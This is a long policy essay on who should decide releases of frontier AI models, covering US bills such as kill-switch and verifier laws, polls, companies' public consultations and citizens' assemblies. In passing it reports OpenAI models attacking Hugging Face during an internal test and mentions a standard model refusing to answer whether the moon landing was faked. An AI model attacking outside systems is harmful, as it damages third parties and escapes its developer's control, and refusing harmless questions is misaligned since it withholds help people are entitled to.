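Opponents argue that approval would slow useful inventions without making anyone much safer. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) contrasts models with medicines. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so researchers can measure its risks, whereas a model can respond to an almost endless range of requests in ways its developer cannot predict. Lyons thinks a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. He would rely on companies to test their models and on lawsuits to punish them for harm, and he expects industry standards to develop from the results.

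Lyons is right that no test can prove a model safe. But a test can show that a model is dangerous, so an agency that blocks the models that fail does some good even if passing proves little. And if developers cannot predict how a model will behave, it is odd to leave the release decision to them alone. In May, Lyons cited Mythos Preview as an example of responsible self-policing, but that summer OpenAI's staff misjudged the warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face. Lawsuits would not replace a check before release, because they come after the harm.

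Delaying a release does harm, though, and a broad law would make that harm worse. When Senator John Kennedy tried in September to fast-track a bill requiring kill switches, Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions (News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). The House's AI Kill Switch Act avoids most of this problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If Congress created an approval system, it could set a deadline after which a model may go on sale unless officials have found a specific danger.

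Regulation can also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Lyons points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can afford compliance costs that would keep a start-up out of the market, and that in 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring a verifier only for developers that, over three years, have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

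Exempting smaller companies protects start-ups but leaves a gap, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A smaller company could publish the weights of a dangerous model that no verifier had examined. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would cover the company if it had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, but he might not learn of the danger in time. Officials could raise that computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover equally dangerous models trained with less computing. Paying for smaller companies' tests would protect competition better than exempting those companies.

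Foreign competitors and open weights are the hardest problem for any national law. Suppose an agency holds back the hospital-hacking model and a Chinese company publishes the weights of a similar one six months later. The gang can download it, and no American official can switch it off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The AI Kill Switch Act would miss most open models because it covers companies that run a system themselves and sell access to it.

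This limits what a law can achieve, but a law could still help. Six months would give hospitals time to repair their systems, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. An American law could also stop American companies from publishing dangerous weights, and an order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model. To go further, the United States would need agreements with other governments. Chinese regulators already decide which chatbots may launch in China, so they could carry out such an agreement if their government wanted one.

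### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, none of the main federal bills had become law.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Put CAISI on a legal footing, require reports of safety incidents and override state laws on model development for three years | Draft published on 4 June; its sponsors then split it up |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | License verifiers and allow emergency suspensions | Introduced on 23 July; referred to two House committees |
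| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Require companies to keep the means of shutting models down, and let Homeland Security order them to do so | Introduced on 23 July; in the Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Introduced in September |

The first of these was a 269-page discussion draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if filed as a single bill. Eleven smaller bills containing most of it passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The draft's main Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

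The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, so it may win support from both. The main dispute is over state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the original bill would override closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan, its main Democratic sponsor, outlined changes on 19 November that would let states keep stricter rules. The changes would also let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. This would fix a weakness Fathom had identified, which was that the government could step in only when a catastrophe was close. A week later, Trahan had not published the new text.

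Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and he wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill might not have applied to that attack. It covers systems that companies offer to outsiders and excludes structured tests, but the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use.

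A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would leave much less to officials by banning superintelligence outright. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. If Congress passed the bill, elected legislators would have made the most important decision themselves, which gives the ban a stronger democratic basis than a vague instruction to an agency. But a ban has to define its target very precisely. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill's list of "precursor" traits would criminalise AI that already exists.

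None of the four bills requires approval before every release. A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal comes closer. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, AI companies would need federal charters, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more. That would give elected politicians a direct say over who may build frontier models, but it would also give companies a strong reason to lobby them.

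### A lawsuit and a new Congress

Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *Claims Journal* reported that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

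The nonprofits may struggle to show they are entitled to sue, because California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an association could meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight a practice, which may help the nonprofits. The companies could argue that California has already chosen to regulate frontier models through disclosure. But the same court held in 1999 that a legislature does not make a practice lawful merely by failing to prohibit it. If the nonprofits won, a judge would have to decide how much risk the public should bear, with little guidance from legislators beyond the word "unfair".

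The midterm elections have improved the prospects for a statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most will need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

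Trump could well veto such a law. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, though some sceptical Republicans might support new rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain. Democrats also disagree about who should write the rules. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' powers.

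The new majorities will be able to investigate without the president's signature. Their committees can demand the voluntary framework that officials kept secret in August and question the people who ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. This result gives the new Congress a reason to act, but does not show whether those voters want officials to approve models before release, suspend them in emergencies or ban them.

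## What does the public want, and have companies' consultations changed anything?

Anthropic, an AI company, commissioned one of the largest surveys of whom Americans trust to make decisions about AI. For the first wave of its Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts had the highest, at 43%. About 71% thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

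Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself. But its results also weaken the case for officials taking over, because only 20% of the Americans it surveyed trusted the federal government with these decisions. Since 71% wanted the government involved, at least half wanted a role for a government they did not trust. Anthropic also asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas, and a majority supported more than a minimal role only in privacy and child safety. The 71% figure therefore does not show support for government approval of each release.

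Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to weaken the demand for oversight. The about 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other people did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved.

YouGov finished its interviews almost four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but later polls also found strong support for outside control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, a Korean news report, the pollsters questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, and 74% did not trust the companies' leaders.

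Few pollsters ask about release itself. One exception is *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), which reports an October poll of 2,000 American adults by the campaign group Demand Progress. Asked whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them", 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. In the published results, this question comes straight after one that mentions biological weapons and blackmail, which may have raised the share who said yes. The question also mentions no drawbacks to such a rule. No test can prove a model safe, so the rule, taken literally, would stop every release, and most respondents probably had something weaker in mind.

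British opinion looks similar. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the UK for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025). They found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Such a power is closer to the European Commission's power of recall than to approval before release.

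### What the polls leave out

Poll answers depend heavily on the options offered. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards were put in place. When Quinnipiac offered both a pause and a slowdown, 30% chose a pause and 47% a slowdown, while 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Many people who accept a pause when a poll offers nothing milder may prefer a slowdown.

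People can also support a policy without caring much about it. When Anthropic asked Americans in 2025 to pick the three things that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Only 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% chose slowing development. These figures might be higher now, but they suggest that many people who approve of outside control when asked would push for something else first.

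It is even harder to establish which trade-offs the public would accept. Austin quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, and argues that the vast majority would refuse this trade. Polling gives her view some support. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But no pollster told respondents how many bad things they would have to accept, or what they would get in return.

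Some of the public's wishes also conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews in mid-September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Doing both would be hard unless China slowed down too, so an official deciding whether to release a model may have to choose between them.

Most respondents also answer without preparation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) tries to correct for this by giving people background on AI before asking what they think of proposed regulations. The answers are closer to informed opinion, but whoever writes the background can influence them.

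These surveys also don't show that people want to make release decisions themselves. Someone who wants independent safety standards may have no interest in reading them. The high trust in experts suggests that many people would rather delegate the decision to someone competent who doesn't work for the company.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Companies have also consulted the public in ways that go beyond polling. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the best-documented attempt, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, which trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. Anthropic's staff had chosen the original principles, and in the experiment members of the public wrote a different list.

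The team recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. It screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. In Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation reads "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on one another's proposed rules through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

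Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant. The researchers then used the votes to sort participants into two groups with similar opinions, and scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group likely to agree with it:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

A statement with 85% support in both groups would score 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, just below the cut-off, which turned out to be 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other would score only 0.38, far below the cut-off. If the first group were twice as large as the second, that statement would fail even though about 77% of all participants agreed with it.

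*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that this process still involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. But the scoring is much stricter than a simple majority vote, because it protects any minority whose voting pattern is distinct enough to form its own group. With only two groups, a small religious community could still be counted as part of a larger group and lose that protection.

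The researchers' choices also affected the result. They set the cut-off to give the public list 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with an especially large improvement on disability. Human raters found little difference in helpfulness, though the standard model did slightly better on harmlessness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

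These effects are real, and the new constitution probably caused them, because the comparison was controlled. But Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely a model followed its constitution, so the tests do not show that participants got the chatbot they asked for. The model trained on the public's constitution was a research model, though Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from the exercise to train a model it deployed.

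### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began by paying others to design consultations. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments with at least 500 participants each. Suggested topics included how a chatbot should discuss public figures and when it should give medical advice. OpenAI said the results would not bind it, at least for now. It limited the programme to model behaviour because researchers could then test a recommendation by comparing two versions of a model.

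In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, one team asked 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. Another team found guidelines, including one on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. But OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) also reports that opinions often changed, sometimes from day to day, and that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI. A company that wanted a favourable result could get one by choosing where to recruit participants or when to stop collecting responses.

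OpenAI set up a "collective alignment" team to continue the work. Its largest published exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), drew on about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English. Each person saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

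Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt in an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, disagreements over content boundaries and political engagement persisted. OpenAI had some good reasons for caution. Participants judged each answer separately, so someone who liked a persuasive political message was not considering what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter. But OpenAI never took its final proposals back to participants, so they could not correct any misunderstandings. It also did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the changes, so their effect on model behaviour is unknown.

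In January 2026 OpenAI turned the same study into a tool for measuring models. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers, which participants had written or rated. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tool matched the crowd's combined ranking about three-quarters of the time. Outsiders can now check how far a model departs from what these participants wanted, though OpenAI has no duty to close the gap.

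### Meta's forums and Anthropic's open invitation

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online Community Forum on how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues report that the forums' results inform Meta's policies and products but do not bind the company.

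Anthropic's newest exercise is less structured. In *Inviting hard questions* (9 July 2026), the company asked anyone to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to report publicly what it was doing about them. It had already surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and held dozens of focus groups. An open invitation reaches people that a sampling firm would miss, but it mostly attracts those who already care, and Anthropic decides what counts as an answer. Participants can ask who decides about releases, and the company's own examples include "Who decides the rules for AI?", but the exercise gives them no part in those decisions.

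### Behaviour, not release

Nearly all these exercises were about how a chatbot should behave once people were using it. Participants could help decide whether Claude explains the moon landing or refuses to discuss it, but not whether Anthropic should sell a model that finds flaws in hospital software. In the constitution exercise, moderators removed statements that could not be put into effect through a list of principles, such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity. They would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic delay a release.

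The clearest exception is an early pilot that OpenAI ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in June 2023. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, Andresen (2023) reports that members of the US public helped rank the risks of AI, and that the ranking would inform developers' model testing and "release criteria". This division of work was promising, because the public said which dangers worried it most and experts judged what they could test for. But neither organisation appears to have published an example of a release that the ranking delayed or changed.

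OpenAI had accepted the principle a month earlier, when it wrote in its call for grant applications that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". It then funded work on how AI systems should behave, not on whether they should be released. Comparing two versions of a chatbot is easier than comparing a world in which a company released a model with one in which it did not. That is a reason to start with behaviour, but it does not justify leaving out release decisions.

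### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues designed their Democracy Levels to show how much power an organisation has handed over. They borrowed the idea from the scale for self-driving cars, which measures how much of the driving the machine does. The last column below applies the levels to a model that is good at hacking.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What this could mean for a release |
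|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the company | Participants advise against selling the model, and the company does as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The company must withhold the model unless it can veto the decision by rules it fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must withhold the model if it can |
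| 4 | Starts automatically and binds the company | A new process begins whenever a model crosses a set threshold |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic institutions also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. The framework's example is a company at level 2 for releasing models and level 4 for the rules on how they behave.

The levels measure a process's power, not its quality, so Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants represent the population, know enough, have time to deliberate and can resist manipulation. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because its rulings bind the company and follow a regular process, but it was not designed to represent the public. The Community Forums are meant to represent the public but only advise the company. Giving a badly run process more power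 could make matters worse. For example, if OpenAI had let online recruits make a binding decision on a release, it would have given power to an unrepresentative group that liked AI more than most people do.

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI and the Community Forums at level 1. They did not rate the other exercises below; the ratings given for those are based on their definitions.

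| Exercise | Participants | What the company did with the answers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk pilot, 2023 | Members of the US public | Planned to use them in tests and release criteria | 1 |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Trained a research model and used one clause in a deployed one | 1 |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | At least 500 planned for each of ten teams | Set up a team to develop the methods | 1 at most |
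| Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Used them to inform policies and products | 1 |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Changed parts of the Model Spec after an internal review | 1 |
| CoVal, 2026 | The same people, and 297 new ones for the follow-up | Published data and a measuring tool | 1 at most |
| Public Record and hard questions, 2026 | 51,993 Americans, then anyone | Published the survey and promised to report its actions | 0 |

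The last row gets a zero because people who answer a survey or send in a question are not making a decision together, though they may still influence the company.

### Market research or practice?

Critics say these consultations are really market research, because the company picks the topic, recruits the participants and keeps whatever results suit it. A firm that sells chatbots would want to know what people like in them even if it had no interest in democracy. OpenAI gives this criticism some support when it says that public input is less likely to change the Model Spec's higher-ranking rules.

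Market research can do good, for example by helping a company serve people with disabilities better. It would be a problem, though, if a company presented such research as public permission for its releases.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations need practice before they can hand over real power, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. Huang and colleagues' experiment showed that a company can turn public votes into measurable changes in a model. The teams OpenAI funded learned how much recruitment can skew a result, and some of them found that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI. OpenAI described its grants as a complement to government regulation.

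This reply was convincing in 2023, when nobody had tried most of these methods on AI, but it is less convincing in December 2026. If the exercises were steps towards binding decisions, at least one company should by now have moved up a level on some minor issue. Companies now consult more people, but none of the exercises above has gone beyond level 1, and Anthropic's large efforts this year rank below the one it ran in 2023.

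Ovadya and colleagues point out that Collective Constitutional AI could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had committed in advance to how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. Promising to adopt the result would have raised it to level 3. Neither commitment required a technical breakthrough, and Anthropic could have made either one for a research model at almost no commercial risk.

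Companies have a better excuse for not consulting the public about releases, because secrecy and speed make it hard to do so for a particular model. OpenAI gave its grant teams about 14 weeks to run their experiments and report, which is longer than Anthropic kept Mythos-level capabilities off general sale. But a company could consult people about its release criteria before it has a model to test. It could ask how strict a filter should be with legitimate users, or how long defenders should have a hacking model before everyone else gets it. Participants could answer without seeing secret test results, and the company could publish in advance the only grounds on which it would overrule them.

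## Could a citizens' assembly make the decision?

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations or decisions. Its members have much longer to think than people who answer a company's survey, and a law could make their conclusions binding.

### How an assembly works

Organisers usually begin by inviting thousands of people at random, most of whom ignore the invitation. When the UK Parliament set up a climate assembly in 2020, it sent 30,000 letters and got about 1,750 volunteers for 110 places. Organisers then draw members from the volunteers by stratified lottery, which selects a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. This corrects for graduates volunteering more often, but the members are still all people who were keen enough to reply.

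Members next hear from and question experts who disagree with one another. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers then plan the seating so that each small group mixes people of different backgrounds and attitudes. Facilitators stop anyone from dominating the conversation. At the end, members vote, and organisers often pass on only recommendations that win more than 75% support.

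### What 100 people can represent

Suppose that 60% of a country's people would oppose releasing a model if they had heard all the evidence. A random draw of 100 people would contain 60 opponents on average. The standard error, which measures how much the result varies from one draw to another, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

or about five percentage points. About 95% of draws would therefore contain between 50 and 70 opponents, and fewer than 2% would produce a majority for release. If the country were split 52% to 48%, however, the assembly would have a majority for the less popular side about 31% of the time. An assembly of this size can detect a clear public preference but is unreliable when opinion is close.

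A 75% threshold changes this, because whoever chose the default would in effect have made the decision. With 60% of the country opposed, the chance that at least 75 members would vote against release is only about 0.1%. The model would almost certainly go on sale if the assembly had to object to stop it, and almost certainly wouldn't if the company needed the assembly's approval.

Small groups are harder to represent. In a randomly selected assembly of 100, a community that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of getting no seats, unless the organisers reserve one. If the assembly were global, each member would represent about 82 million people. India and China would have about 17 or 18 seats each and the United States about four, while Kenya would have roughly an even chance of getting none. Still, a patient in Kenya would be as likely to get a seat as an engineer in San Francisco,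 whereas no existing electorate gives them an equal say over an American model.

### A witness for a global slowdown

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of frontier AI. They begin their argument with why companies and countries keep racing.

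Axios called the race between companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a "stag hunt", a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so he leaves only if he doubts the others will stay.

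Some made-up numbers show why the difference matters. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* to it on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Slowing down is better when *q* is above two-thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing against a rival that slows down would be worth more than 4, say 5, and the company would do better to race however likely its rival was to slow down.

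Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. With five companies, each needs all four of the others to hold back. If a company is 90% sure of each of the others, and their choices are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four will hold back, which is slightly too low for it to slow down. If it were 95% sure of each, it would be 81% sure of all four and would slow down voluntarily.

Landemore and Tang argue that this kind of assurance takes both verification and a witness everyone believes. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some verification. But the companies hire them and write the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly could be more convincing because its members would own no stake in any company and take no orders from the US or Chinese government.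 This could also help within the United States, where companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules.

It is doubtful that everyone wants a joint slowdown, though. As Austin recounts, Trump threatened AI companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission spoke of the need to win the race "absolutely". Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports a milder message from the White House adviser David Sacks, who told companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Even Amodei, who called for slower progress, wrote that American and allied companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China.

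An official who insists on winning may fear what the other country would do with a lead. If so, proof that the other side had slowed down could change the official's mind. But if the official wants the lead for its own sake, the race is a prisoner's dilemma after all, and a witness can't end it. The witness would also have to be credible. American officials might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and Chinese officials might suspect whoever paid for the assembly.

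Landemore has also worried that a global assembly would take too long. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, she proposed starting with a vast online consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The result would have about as much legal force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments harm their reputations by ignoring it.

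If the process started this way, people would take part through the companies' own products. Landemore admits that chatbots are not neutral, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found many have more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. She relies on the later stages to correct the draft.

A global assembly of this kind would take over part of the decision about when to release a model. The company would still choose who got access, at what price and with what filters. It could also ignore the assembly's view on timing unless companies or governments had agreed to be bound by it.

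### Letting citizens choose a model's principles

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a scheme that one country could adopt alone. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months, then serve for two years. They would pick three "constitutions", the documents that companies use to train a model's values and behaviour. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. The federal government would then buy only models trained on one of the three chosen.

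A company could refuse and give up its federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer approved models too. But Anthropic risked its federal business in 2026 rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, so a company with strong views about its model might well refuse. The council could also choose the three biggest developers' existing constitutions, in which case little would change except that citizens would have approved them.

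Frazier's council would affect only the terms of release, and only for models sold to the government. It would not decide whether, when or to whom a company released a model. A constitution can prohibit a model from helping anyone attack a hospital, but the council could not stop a company from selling a model that criminals had learned to trick.

Abiri goes further in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) and proposes that every powerful model used in a country, by the government or by private companies, be trained on a constitution that the public helped write. Abiri borrows an "hourglass" process from scholars of constitution-making. Officials would first teach people about AI. Members of the public would then propose ideas through hearings, online consultations and citizens' assemblies. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives of interested groups would draft the text,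 with some protection from publicity so that they could compromise. The public would then debate the draft and ratify it in a referendum or through an elected body.

The protected stage is a weak point because members of the public might ask for a strict rule, get back a vague one, and have to accept or reject the whole document. Ratification still gives them more power than any company consultation has given them.

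A special court would hear complaints that a model had broken the constitution. Its rulings would become examples for training later models. Abiri accepts that companies cannot keep retraining models already in use, so a ruling might do little for the person who brought the case. He also leaves open whether US courts would treat compulsory training on public principles as forced speech.

Abiri's plan would limit companies' authority over releases more than Frazier's would, at least in its strictest version, under which a company that ignored the constitution could not lawfully deploy its model. A weaker version would instead give companies that comply protection from lawsuits. Once a model complied, the company would still decide when to release it and to whom. The plan would be much less effective for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it to ignore its principles.

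| Proposal | What citizens would decide | What the company would keep | What would make companies comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | How fast frontier AI should advance | Access, prices, filters and terms | Trust that rivals are complying too |
| Frazier's council | Which three constitutions qualify for federal contracts | Whether, when and to whom to release | The loss of federal contracts |
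| Abiri's public constitution | The principles that every frontier model must learn | When and to whom to release a compliant model | Fines or the loss of legal protection |

### What happened after earlier assemblies

The best-known success is Ireland's assembly on abortion, which had 99 members and a judge as chair. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee examined their report, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 just over 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The members had predicted the public's view much better than many politicians.

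That does not always happen. Another Irish assembly recommended changing what the constitution says about the family and care. The government weakened the assembly's wording on care before putting two amendments to voters in March 2024, and voters rejected both by large margins.

A leader can promise a citizens' assembly more influence than it gets, as happened in France. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of a climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". They worked for about nine months and produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and his government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

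Assemblies on digital technology have had less influence. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes Canadian assemblies that called for a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more openness about algorithms. A government bill in 2024 would have created a similar regulator and ombudsperson for online safety, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In 2026 about 150 randomly selected EU citizens discussed democracy, including AI, over three months. The European Commission said their 23 recommendations would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. None of these assemblies could decide whether a model was released.

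There is good evidence that people change their minds when they deliberate. In 2019, researchers at Stanford brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country before applying to come back legally fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards. The researchers also surveyed a control group who had not attended, so they could rule out the news as the main cause. The event was a "deliberative poll", which ends with a questionnaire instead of joint recommendations, but the talking and listening are much the same as in a citizens' assembly.

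When members of an assembly change their minds, they may have learned something, or they may have followed the slant of the briefing material. Both effects could be large for AI, where most people start with little knowledge.

### Speed, secrecy and framing

An assembly is too slow to decide on most releases. The EU panel took three months, and Frazier's council would need that long just to train its members. Anthropic put Mythos-level capabilities on general sale two months after announcing that they were too dangerous. A council that was already trained could respond within days, but companies would know its members' names for two years and could invite them to dinners or hint at future jobs.

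*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that giving assembly members enough information to diagnose a technical incident could create new dangers. Juries sometimes hear sensitive evidence, so members could promise confidentiality. They would also rarely need the most dangerous details. For example, to decide how long hospitals should have a hacking model before everyone else gets it, they would need to know roughly how many attacks each option would cause, but not how to carry one out. But they would have to trust whoever gave them the estimate. If only the developer provided it, the developer could steer the decision.

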